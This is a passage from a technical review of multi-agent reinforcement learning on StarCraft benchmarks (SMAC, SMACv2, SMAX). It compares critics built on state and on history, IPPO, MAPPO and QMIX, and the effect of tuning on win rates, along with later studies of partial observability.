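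Standard SMAC battles probably offer few such occasions, because the script sends the enemy units towards the agents. The battles are also repetitive. If a battle unfolds in nearly the same way every time, a given state nearly always follows the same history, so the critic has few different histories to average over. The open-loop results of Ellis and colleagues suggest that some SMAC maps are close to this, so the bias could be small on those maps even if distant units mattered.

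Lyu and colleagues base their own explanation on what they call an agent-centered observation model, in which each agent observes itself and the units within a certain distance, and the state determines exactly what it observes. They argue that reactive policies are often optimal or nearly so in such tasks. On some SMAC maps, they say, information about distant units rarely affects an agent's decisions.

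When a team reaches the same state in two different ways, each agent sees the same nearby units both times, and only its memories of units outside its sight range can differ. Facts such as its own cooldown are part of the state, so they are the same both times. If distant units rarely matter, the different memories rarely change the agent's actions, so $D$ is small, and therefore so is the bias.

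Lyu and colleagues narrowed their claim from SMAC agents in general in 2022 to some tasks by 2023. They support it by pointing out that agents can act only within a limited range, which fits the range argument of Ellis and colleagues. But a unit that is too far away to shoot can still be a reason to retreat or wait, so the limited range doesn't prove their claim.

### COMA with three critics

Lyu and colleagues trained COMA on SMAC with a state-based critic, a history-based critic and a history-state critic. They used 20 training runs for each critic and five maps: 2s_vs_1sc, 3m (three Marines against three), 2s3z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane.

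COMA is a fairly severe test for a biased critic, because the actors learn only from the critic's estimates. For agent $i$, the update uses

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is what the teammates did. Any error that changes the ranking of the agent's actions goes straight into the policy.

The state-based critic performed best overall in most of the battles, and in some it did better than the history-based critic. Lyu and colleagues don't name the exceptions, and they show learning curves but no table of win rates, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. They report similar trends for simpler actor-critic methods.

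The choice of maps limits what the result can show. Samvelyan and colleagues labelled 2s_vs_1sc, 2s3z and 1c3s5z as easy, and 3m is a small extra map outside the standard 14. On 2s3z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, Ellis and colleagues found that MAPPO agents with no observations did as well as agents with them. If agents can win without using most of what they see, their histories can hardly matter, so ignoring history does a critic little harm.

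The experiment is therefore good evidence that the bias is harmless on maps where we would expect it to be. It is much weaker evidence for 5m_vs_6m, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where neither open-loop method found a good policy. A state-based critic should be riskier on those maps, although playing them well may require only current observations, not memory of past ones.

### Shorter inputs are easier to learn from

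Lack of bias explains why the state-based critic did no worse than the others, but not why it did better. With exact values, an unbiased state-based critic can at best match a history-based one, so any advantage must arise because the critics' value estimates are inexact.

Lyu and colleagues think that SMAC's state is easier to learn from than each agent's history. An agent's observation is roughly the state with distant units blanked out, and the agent's history is a long series of these observations.

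The difference in size is large even on 3m. By the formulas for all-Marine battles given earlier, each agent observes 30 numbers, has nine possible actions, and the global state holds 48 numbers. After 20 timesteps, or ten seconds of play, the joint history contains

$$3 \times (20 \times 30 + 19 \times 9) = 2{,}313$$

numbers. A recurrent network reads them a step at a time, so it never faces all of them at once, but it still has to learn which to keep. The history-state critic has the same difficulty. It receives the 48 useful numbers along with everything else, which could explain why it didn't overtake the state-based critic on most of these maps.

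Lyu and colleagues compared two critics that don't use the state, one that receives the joint history and one that receives only a single agent's history. Both are unbiased in theory, but the joint-history critic was less stable on 3m. They attribute this to the extra variance from the teammates' histories and actions. Whatever the cause, a history-based critic can do worse than another critic for reasons other than bias.

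The state could also make the updates less noisy because it includes the teammates' cooldowns and enemies that no agent can see.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that a state-based critic will do well on SMAC, so more win rates of the same kind won't distinguish them, but three other experiments could.

The most direct would measure how much the history adds once the state is known. One would freeze a trained team's policies, record a large number of battles, and train two networks to predict the discounted reward that followed each joint action. One network would receive the state and the joint action, and the other would receive the joint history as well. If both learn as well as possible, the difference between their mean squared errors is

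$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\mathbf{h} \mid s, \mathbf{a}}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big)\big].$$

This difference is zero exactly when $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ is the same for every history that leads to a given state, in which case there is no bias. A clearly nonzero difference would mean that histories matter and bias is possible. If the state-based critic still trained better teams on the same map, the better explanation would be that it is easier to learn. The experiment in which Ellis and colleagues hid features from a value network suggests that the method is practical.

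Longer training would also help show whether bias matters. More data and larger networks reduce the errors of a history-based critic, but not the bias of a state-based one. If the state-based critic learns faster at first and the history-state critic later overtakes it, as in Predator and Prey, the likely cause is bias. If the two stay level however long they train, the bias is probably too small to matter.

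An experiment that is easier to run would change how hard the input is to learn from without changing the information in it, for example by padding the state with useless or repeated numbers until it is as long as a history. If the state-based critic then lost its advantage, that advantage would have come from the short input.

### Four inputs for MAPPO's critic

Yu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this last one, testing four inputs for MAPPO's critic on SMAC. The sizes in the table come from the formulas for SMAC's default features, which may differ slightly from the features they used.

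| Input to the critic | Contents | Size in 5m_vs_6m | Size in 27m_vs_30m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined observations | the local observations of all agents | 275 | 7,695 |
| Supplied state | SMAC's global state | 98 | 1,170 |
| Agent-specific state | the global state and one agent's own observation | 153 | 1,455 |
| Pruned agent-specific state | the same, without the repeated features | under 153 | under 1,455 |

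The joined observations worked poorly, especially on maps with many agents. The supplied state did better but underperformed on the harder maps, which Yu and colleagues attribute to missing local information. Both agent-specific inputs did well, and pruning helped on only a few maps. They recommend giving the critic both global and local features while keeping the input short.

The poor results for joined observations fit the idea that long inputs are hard to learn from, but they don't prove it, because joined observations leave out the cooldowns and any enemy that no agent can see. The critic therefore had less information as well as a longer input.

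The gain from adding an agent's own observation to the state is more revealing. On a fixed map, the state already determines almost everything in that observation, so adding it provides very little new information. But the state gives each unit's position relative to the centre of the map, so the critic has to compute how far every Marine is from every enemy. The observation lists those distances for one agent, along with which enemies it can attack. If listing them directly improves results on hard maps, the form of the critic's input matters a good deal on SMAC, apart from any question of bias.

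The effect of pruning is less clear. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the median win rate was 84% with the pruned input and 63% with the full one, but the standard deviations across six runs were 34 and 19 points.

None of this shows that a critic with only the state is safe. A critic that also receives local information is not purely state-based, and Lyu and colleagues describe MAPPO's value estimate as using both history and state. The history removes the bias. Adding only the latest observation would not, because on SMAC the state already determines that observation. A critic with a memory of past states can also remove the bias, even if its input at each step is only the state. Those states determine what every agent observed and include the agents' last actions, so the critic has the same information as a history-state critic.

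MAPPO also depends less on its critic than COMA does. Yu and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which blends the rewards the team received with the critic's estimates of what will follow, in proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The critic's estimate for the next timestep has a weight of $\gamma(1 - \lambda)$, which is about 5% at the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, compared with 99% in a one-step update. Its estimates for later timesteps also count, but they are combined with more of the real rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic serves only as a baseline, and Lyu and colleagues note that a state-based baseline leaves the gradient unbiased. So a critic with substantial errors could still train MAPPO agents fairly well, and a good result with MAPPO is weaker evidence about bias than the same result with COMA.

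## Does global information raise scores on SMAC?

MAPPO's critic uses the global state and IPPO's does not, but neither algorithm gives agents the state during battles. If MAPPO's teams win more battles, the global state must have helped them learn. Comparing algorithms that train with and without the state therefore measures how much it helps training. On SMAC it seemed to help a great deal in 2019 and much less by 2021, after researchers had tuned the same algorithms more carefully.

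### The first scores

Samvelyan and colleagues published the benchmark with results for several algorithms. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns action values from its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' action values and train the sum to predict the team's reward. Neither uses the global state, whereas QMIX uses it in its mixing network and COMA uses it in its critic. The table gives the median percentage of test battles won at the end of training.

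| Battle | IQL | VDN | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 2s3z | 75 | 97 | 99 | 43 |
| 3s5z | 10 | 84 | 97 | 1 |
| 1c3s5z | 21 | 91 | 97 | 31 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 34 | 97 | 97 | 7 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 99 | 94 | 85 | 64 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 49 | 70 | 70 | 1 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
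| 27m_vs_30m | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No algorithm succeeded on corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QMIX was the only one to make progress on MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m. It averaged 65% over all 14 maps, compared with 53% for VDN and 31% for IQL. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, reports that QMIX beat other algorithms on SMAC, "most notably VDN".

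These numbers made the global state look valuable, but QMIX also has a mixing network that can combine the agents' values in ways that VDN's plain sum cannot. COMA had the state too and did worst, averaging about 18%. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed this to poor sample efficiency, since COMA, unlike the other three algorithms, cannot learn repeatedly from stored battles.

### Better tuning with the same information

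By early 2021, researchers had reported that several new algorithms beat QMIX. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) found that much of the improvement came from details of the code, so they applied such details to QMIX. Replacing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, added 100 percentage points on corridor. On 6h_vs_8z, a longer period of random exploration added 38 points, although an even longer one made learning collapse. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, a larger network added 18 points.

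None of these changes gave the algorithm new information about the battle. Hu and colleagues first tuned QMIX separately for each map. Then, for a fairer comparison, they chose one set of settings for each algorithm by tuning on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The table shows the percentage of battles won on six of the harder maps.

| Battle | QMIX, before tuning | QMIX, tuned for each map | QMIX, one group of settings | VDN, one group of settings |
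|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 | 75 | 43 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The last two columns matter most. In 2019, VDN won 1% of battles on MMM2 and none on 27m_vs_30m. With better settings, it won 96% and 100%, still without the global state. A large gap, of 32 points, remained only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. That gap could come from the state or from the more flexible mixing, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

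Hu and colleagues attribute VDN's success to the structure of SMAC's reward. One can credit each point of damage to the agent that dealt it, split the bonus for a kill among the agents near the enemy, and split the bonus for winning among the whole team. The team's value is then roughly a sum of individual values, as VDN assumes. This assumption can hold whether or not the agents see much of the battle.

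### How much room is left

With settings tuned for each map, QMIX won 100% of battles on 11 of the 14 standard maps in 2021. It won 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, and 90% on 5m_vs_6m. These are the best medians after a lot of tuning, so they somewhat overstate how well QMIX usually does. Still, results from 2025 and 2026 can improve on the best 2021 win rates by at most ten percentage points on any standard map. By 2021, SMAC was close to saturated as a test of how often a well-tuned team can win.

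Newer papers can still report much lower scores. In the 2025 study of sight ranges discussed earlier, QMIX won only 10% of its battles on 5m_vs_6m with the usual range. A recent algorithm can therefore beat the QMIX in its own paper by a wide margin yet be no better than the QMIX of 2021.

### Agents that never use the global state

Comparing IPPO with MAPPO gives a more direct test. In November 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their IPPO results after 10 million timesteps with MAPPO results from an anonymous paper from two months earlier.

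| Battle | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

They also replaced the local critics in their own code with critics that received the full state, and win rates fell substantially on a selection of hard maps. They suggest that the state may be too large, or contain too much that is irrelevant to the task, for the extra information to help.

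PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy did help. Without any such limits, IPPO becomes an ordinary independent actor-critic method, which did poorly on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate did not produce the same benefit. "Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?" suggests that the limit prevents sudden changes in one agent's behaviour from upsetting what its teammates have learned. IPPO had no more information than IQL but did far better, so IQL's poor scores in 2019 are weak evidence that agents need the global state.

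Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with the same code and tuning effort for both algorithms, on 23 maps with six training runs each. MAPPO's critic received either the full or the pruned agent-specific input described earlier. The table gives median win rates on the six hardest maps.

| Battle | IPPO | MAPPO, full input | MAPPO, pruned input | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
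| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 63.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| corridor | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |

MAPPO's earlier large deficit on corridor and 6h_vs_8z disappeared, so it probably came from the implementation or the critic's input. On 22 of the 23 maps, the win rates of IPPO and MAPPO with the pruned input were within four percentage points of each other, and one battle in a 32-battle test is worth about three.

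The exception is 27m_vs_30m, where global information helped. MAPPO's win rate was 24 points higher than IPPO's with the pruned input and 16 points higher with the full one. The battle has 57 units, so a single agent's observation probably leaves out more of the fight than on other maps, which gives a critic limited to that observation less information for estimating value. The trained MAPPO agents also acted without the missing information, and Ellis and colleagues found that agents with no observations could often win on this map, so the gain doesn't mean that agents needed that information to act.

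MAPPO with the pruned input also has a small but consistent advantage over IPPO elsewhere. Its median was higher on nine maps, equal on 14 and never lower. The full input contains the same information, but with it MAPPO was ahead on six maps and behind on five, so the advantage seems to come from the form of the input.

MAPPO did significantly better when its critic received less of the global state for dead agents. After an agent dies, the global state still describes the battle around it. Yu and colleagues replaced this input with zeros and the agent's identity number. Agents were dead in only about 20% of timesteps, so the critic trained on few of the original inputs for dead agents and probably predicted values from them badly.

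Sharing network weights mattered much more than sharing the state. When each MAPPO agent had its own networks, the win rate fell from 88% to 11% on 6h_vs_8z, from 91% to 13% on MMM2 and from 89% to 44% on 5m_vs_6m. IPPO's training is "independent" only in that each critic's input is local. Its agents share weights, so each one also learns from the others' experience, and they receive the team's reward, which includes damage done far outside their own sight.

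### Why both critics push the policy the same way

There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar scores. Lyu and colleagues proved that a critic with one agent's history and a critic with the joint history give the same expected gradient if both have learned their values exactly. They first published the result in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

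Let $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ be the reward the team can expect when agent $i$ has history $h_i$ and takes action $a_i$. The agent doesn't know what its teammates have seen or what they are about to do, so this value is an average over all the possibilities:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

The gradient with a joint-history critic, $g_h$, is the average of $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. We can take it in two stages, as with the history-state critic, but this time we fix $h_i$ and $a_i$ and average over the teammates' histories and actions first. The term $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ doesn't change during this stage, so it moves outside the inner average:

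$$g_h = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

The last expression is the gradient with the local critic. The local critic averages over the teammates while it learns its values, whereas with the joint-history critic this averaging happens in the policy updates.

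Dec-Tiger shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the agents listen twice and then open the safer door, as in the earlier example, and agent 1 has heard one growl from the left. There is a 74.5% chance that its teammate also heard the left, in which case listening again is worth $-1.0$. Otherwise the growls came from opposite sides, and listening again is worth $-52.7$. A joint-history critic uses one of these two values in each update. A local critic always uses their average,

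$$0.745 \times (-1.0) + 0.255 \times (-52.7) \approx -14.2.$$

Over many episodes, the average update to agent 1's policy is the same with either critic, but the joint-history critic's updates vary much more than the local critic's. Lyu and colleagues prove that their variance is always at least as large. They expect this disadvantage to be partly offset in practice, because a local critic's values are harder to learn from rewards that depend on things it can't see.

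The averaging argument extends to a critic that receives the joint history and the global state, since that critic also has the correct expected gradient. This is close to comparing IPPO and MAPPO when both have memory, but the theorem doesn't cover them exactly because PPO's limit on updates treats good and bad outcomes differently. Averaging the limited updates therefore doesn't give quite the same result as averaging the outcomes first. The theorem doesn't apply to QMIX and VDN, which don't use policy gradients.

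In experiments with 20 training runs per method, the two history-based critics performed similarly on SMAC and most other tasks. Where they differed clearly, the local critic usually did better. On Dec-Tiger, agents trained with the joint-history critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the joint-history critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

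### What equal scores can mean

The theorem makes equal win rates for IPPO and MAPPO much weaker evidence that SMAC agents don't need global information. It holds for every Dec-POMDP, including ones where agents badly need to know what their teammates have seen. Two algorithms can have equal scores because neither lets its agents use the hidden information when they act. Widening the agents' sight range, as in the experiments described earlier, is a better test of whether they need it.

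IPPO and MAPPO with the pruned input both won at least 93% of battles on 18 of the 23 maps that Yu and colleagues used, so global information could hardly raise the final scores on those maps. It could still help teams learn faster. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that earlier experiments with QMIX clearly show faster training when the algorithm uses the state.

On two of the remaining five maps, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, the standard deviation of IPPO's win rate across runs was 19 and 33 points, so only a very large advantage would stand out. Results were steadier on 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, where MAPPO's advantage was at most four points. MAPPO was clearly better on the fifth map, 27m_vs_30m. The evidence that the global state adds little to the final score therefore rests mostly on 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, plus many other maps where the agents were already winning nearly every game.

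Differences in tuning can change scores by more than any of these gaps. QMIX won 93% of its battles on 6h_vs_8z with Hu and colleagues' tuning and 9% with Yu and colleagues' tuning, although both groups searched for good settings and published within about a month of each other.

Tuning and implementation can easily change the answer, as an independent comparison shows. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine algorithms without proposing a new one. They chose each algorithm's settings on 3s5z and kept them for the other four SMAC maps. The table shows total reward, which usually has a maximum of about 20. A2C is a simpler actor-critic method without PPO's limit on updates. The centralised critics in this comparison received the global state.

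| Battle | PPO, local critic (IPPO) | PPO, state critic (MAPPO) | A2C, local critic | A2C, state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 20.2 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 3s5z | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 19.4 | 18.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that centralised critics are valuable on the harder SMAC maps. Their MMM2 results support this for PPO but not for A2C. On corridor, A2C with local critics earned twice as much reward as A2C with critics that used the global state. IPPO's worst shortfall was on 3s5z, an easy map that they had used for tuning, and Yu and colleagues' IPPO won 97% of its battles there. Total reward is also an imperfect guide to winning, as the arithmetic for 5m_vs_6m showed. These results do not consistently show that the global state helps.

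The cooperative card game Hanabi is a useful comparison because each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic the player's own cards as well. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of a possible 25 and IPPO averaged 20.8, so global information in training can help when teammates know important things that an agent does not. But with two players, MAPPO averaged 23.9 and IPPO 24.0, even though their own cards were still hidden. Equal scores on SMAC therefore can't by themselves show that its agents see nearly everything that matters.

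## Did SMACv2 and SMAX make partial observability matter?

Equal scores can't settle whether hidden information matters in SMAC. Another approach is to change the battles, as Ellis and colleagues did in SMACv2, which they published together with their criticism of SMAC. They also proposed a harder version, the Extended Partial Observability challenge, which hides enemies from most of the team. SMAX, a later rebuild, runs SMAC-style battles without StarCraft II. A 2026 audit using SMAX found signs that hidden information matters even on the original maps.

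### Random armies in random places

SMACv2 makes three changes to the battles. First, it draws the agents' army at random from three unit types of one race at the start of every episode.

| Race | Common types (45% each) | Rare type (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling |

SMACv2 makes some unit types rare because they distort the battle. When teams had many Banelings, for example, the agents learned to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy's Banelings to blow themselves up. The enemy army has the same unit types as the agents' army, and if it is larger, SMACv2 draws the extra units with the same probabilities. A team of five has 21 possible armies, and a team of 20 has 231.

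The second change is random starting positions. In "reflect" battles, the agents' units appear at random points on one side of the map, and the enemies appear at the mirror-image points on the other side. In "surround" battles, the agents start in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals.

These two changes address SMAC's lack of randomness. An agent can no longer win by memorising "walk east for six steps, then attack enemy 2", because it doesn't know in advance where it will start or whether it will be a Stalker or a Zealot.

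The third change gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2 because melee units would otherwise find it too hard to attack. This makes the unit types more distinct, since SMAC's fixed ranges let a Zealot and a Stalker order an attack from the same distance.

None of these changes was designed to hide information from the agents, and SMACv2 agents observe some information that SMAC agents lack, namely their own position on the map. In a reflect battle, an agent that starts 5 units from the left edge can infer that an enemy starts directly across from it, 5 units from the right edge. It can also infer the starting position of the enemy opposite each teammate it sees. If the armies are equal in size, it can infer the enemies' types from its teammates' types. Information that an agent can infer like this doesn't count towards meaningful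 partial observability.

The true ranges may even make the agents' views overlap more. In SMAC, an ally within 3 units of an agent sees every enemy that the agent can attack. A SMACv2 Zealot can attack only enemies within 2 units. If its ally still has a sight range of about 9 units, it sees all of the Zealot's targets from up to about 7 units away.

### What the randomness changed

Ellis and colleagues built 15 standard scenarios, with battles of 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23 for each race. They trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX (a relative of QMIX that combines the agents' values more flexibly) for 10 million timesteps, with three training runs each. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO.

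The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any scenario, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. This is strong evidence that agents need their observations in SMACv2, but not that they need anything they can't observe. For example, if the doors in Dec-Tiger were made of glass and the tiger's side were still random, an open-loop policy would do badly, but agents that looked would open the right door every time.

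The other algorithms won roughly half of the battles between equal armies but very rarely won when the enemy had more units, especially in the 20 against 23 battles. All of them struggled most with the Zerg scenarios. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, and much better in two of the Protoss scenarios, but MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training ended.

MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, and Ellis and colleagues take this as a sign that MAPPO gains little from the global state. As on SMAC, the result is little evidence of what the agents need when they act. The comparison also left out the changes that Yu and colleagues had made to the critic's input, and the form of that input mattered a good deal on SMAC.

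To find out what made SMACv2 harder, Ellis and colleagues removed its features one at a time and retrained MAPPO on the five-unit battles:

- Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles.
- With only one unit type per team, the battles were easier for all three races, although the size of the effect depended on the type.
- With SMAC's fixed ranges in place of the true ones, the battles were only slightly easier.
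- Without memory, the agents did significantly worse but still learned reasonable policies.

The relative loss from removing memory was largest for the Zerg. Ellis and colleagues suggest this is because exploding Banelings also hurt nearby allies, which gives agents a reason to spread out. They conclude that resolving partial observability helps in SMACv2, but that the main difficulty is coping with many different battles.

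The SMACv2 paper also repeated the experiment in which a network predicts a trained team's value estimates while every feature is hidden from it. The table compares SMACv2's five-unit battles with 5m_vs_6m, the SMAC map with the largest error. All figures are percentages of the average value.

| Battle | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden | Difference | Difference based on squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
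| 5m_vs_6m (SMAC) | 21 | 14 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 Protoss (SMACv2) | 18 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 Terran (SMACv2) | 24 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| 5 Zerg (SMACv2) | 33 | 16 | 18 | 29 |

Ellis and colleagues rely on the fourth column, where the smallest value for SMACv2 (12%) is well above the largest for SMAC (7%). However, subtracting one error from the other understates the effect of hiding features when the baseline error is large, as it is in 5m_vs_6m. The squares of independent errors add, so a fairer measure is the square root of the difference between the squared errors, which the last column gives. On that measure, the value for the Protoss battle is only slightly higher than for 5m_vs_6m, but the values for the Terran and Zerg battles are still clearly higher.

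The objection to the original experiment also applies here, since an error in the value needn't change the best action. Enemy health is again the most important feature, and hiding the distances and positions of all teammates added error equal to at most 0.6% of the average value, compared with 0.4% on SMAC.

### Enemies that only one agent can see

Ellis and colleagues designed the Extended Partial Observability challenge (EPO) to supply what the random battles lacked. It keeps SMACv2's random armies and positions, and adds a rule about who can see which enemy. Here is how the rule works for one enemy and a team of six agents, A to F:

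1. At first, no agent has seen the enemy.
2. The enemy comes within A's sight range. A is now its first observer and sees it as normal. If several agents see it in the same timestep, the game picks one of them at random as the first observer.
3. The game makes a random draw for each of the other five agents. With probability $p$, the agent will see this enemy normally whenever it is in range. Otherwise, the agent will not see it for the rest of the episode, even at close range.
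4. If A dies, the next agent that has the enemy within its sight range becomes the new first observer, and the game repeats the draw for the others.

On average, $1 + 5p$ of the six agents can see a given enemy. All six can when $p = 1$, as in SMACv2, and only one can when $p = 0$, the recommended setting.

EPO also removes the action mask, which would otherwise reveal to agent B that an enemy it can't see is within firing range. If an agent chooses an impossible attack, it does nothing for that timestep. The battles are six against five because, in five-against-five battles, more basic problems seemed to keep the choice of target from mattering much.

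This rule creates meaningful partial observability almost by definition. To decide whom to shoot, B needs to know where the enemy is and how much health it has left, which A can see and B can't. The agents can't send each other messages, so B can learn about the enemy only from what A does. If SMAC's default observations apply, B doesn't see A's last action and has to guess it from A's movements and changes in health.

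Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on the challenge with $p$ set to 0, 0.5 and 1, using three runs per setting. The challenge was hard for both algorithms. With $p = 1$, the agents came close to solving some maps, but with $p = 0$ they struggled to win even a modest share of battles. The gap between the two settings was generally smaller for QMIX, perhaps because it makes better use of the global state in training.

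The results for $p = 0.5$ were similar to those for $p = 0$, even though an average of 3.5 agents could see each enemy. A likely reason is that the agents could no longer follow a shared rule such as "shoot the lowest-numbered enemy in range", which works in SMAC because neighbouring agents see much the same enemies. With $p = 0.5$, if neither of two agents was the first to see an enemy, there is a 50% chance that the draw gives both the same result. For five such enemies, the chance that both agents see the same ones is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

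EPO shows that hidden information can decide these battles, since the same armies and algorithms did far worse when most agents couldn't see most enemies. The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ doesn't measure how much better teamwork could do, though, because even the best possible team might win much less often with $p = 0$, when it has to spend time working out what its members know. Ellis and colleagues are unclear about whether an agent can hit an enemy that it can't see. They describe $p = 0$ as a setting where only the first observer can target an enemy, but they expect the other agents to infer which enemies they can attack, which would be pointless if those attacks always failed.

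In an experiment run before the mask was removed, hiding enemies from all but one agent made little difference to the win rate. In those battles, the agents apparently did nearly as well without seeing most enemies, as long as they could tell from the mask which ones they could attack. So randomising the battles forced agents to use some information about the current situation, but they could get much of what they needed from the mask.

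### SMAC without StarCraft

Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) introduced SMAX in *JaxMARL*, a collection of multi-agent environments written in JAX, a Python library that can run programs on graphics processors. They describe SMAX as an approximate reimplementation of SMAC and SMACv2. It includes the original scenarios and others similar to SMACv2's.

SMAX's main advantage is speed. With agents acting at random, the original 2s3z map runs at about 83 timesteps per second, while SMAX runs 10,000 copies of the battle at once, at a combined 2.7 million timesteps per second. This makes it practical to train many more teams on many more maps, which a careful audit of a benchmark requires.

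SMAX's version of a map has the same armies as SMAC's, but several other things differ, and the most important is probably how the enemy behaves. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) describes SMAX's enemy units as decentralised and reactive, with each one chasing the opponents it can see and tending to stick with its target.

The enemy in SMAC is simpler than its "very difficult" label suggests. Michalski and colleagues ran MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor at several difficulty levels, using the same random numbers and agents that acted at random. The enemies behaved identically, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. After removing the computer player as well, they were reasonably certain that StarCraft's built-in AI never gives SMAC's enemy units orders. Instead, each map file contains a single order to move towards a point,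 usually where the agents start, and attack along the way. This makes the enemy very predictable, which may help explain why open-loop agents could win. Wang and colleagues lowered the difficulty in their communication experiments, but this may have had no effect.

The rewards differ too. In SMAX, half of the total reward is for damage and half is for winning, whereas in SMAC's 5m_vs_6m, winning is worth 7.5 of the 20 points (37.5%).

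Agents in SMAX also observe the recent actions of nearby allies and enemies, according to *Oryx* (2025), a study of learning in large teams. SMAC's default observations don't include these actions. In the earlier 5m_vs_6m example, Marine 1 had to guess whether Marine 2 had just fired, but an agent in SMAX might see it. A result for 5m_vs_6m in SMAX therefore doesn't automatically apply to SMAC.

### The 2026 audit

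Tessera and colleagues audited 37 scenarios. Twelve were in SMAX, of which nine were original SMAC maps and three were SMACv2-style maps with 5, 10 and 20 units. The rest included Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked, simple tasks with moving particles, and simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. The researchers tuned the algorithms for each scenario, and agents on the same team did not share network weights.

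Memory proved useful on all nine original maps and all three SMACv2-style maps, but on only one of the five robot tasks and none of the Hanabi or Overcooked scenarios. The test for a gain in reward has a 5% threshold, so chance would produce about two false positives in 37 scenarios and can't explain positive results on all 12 maps.

The table gives the median gains for the SMAX maps in units of the team's total reward, which aren't comparable with SMAC's 20-point scale.

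| Map in SMAX | Gain from memory | Gain from a centralised critic (MAPPO over IPPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| 3s5z | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| 8m | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.23 | 0.14 |
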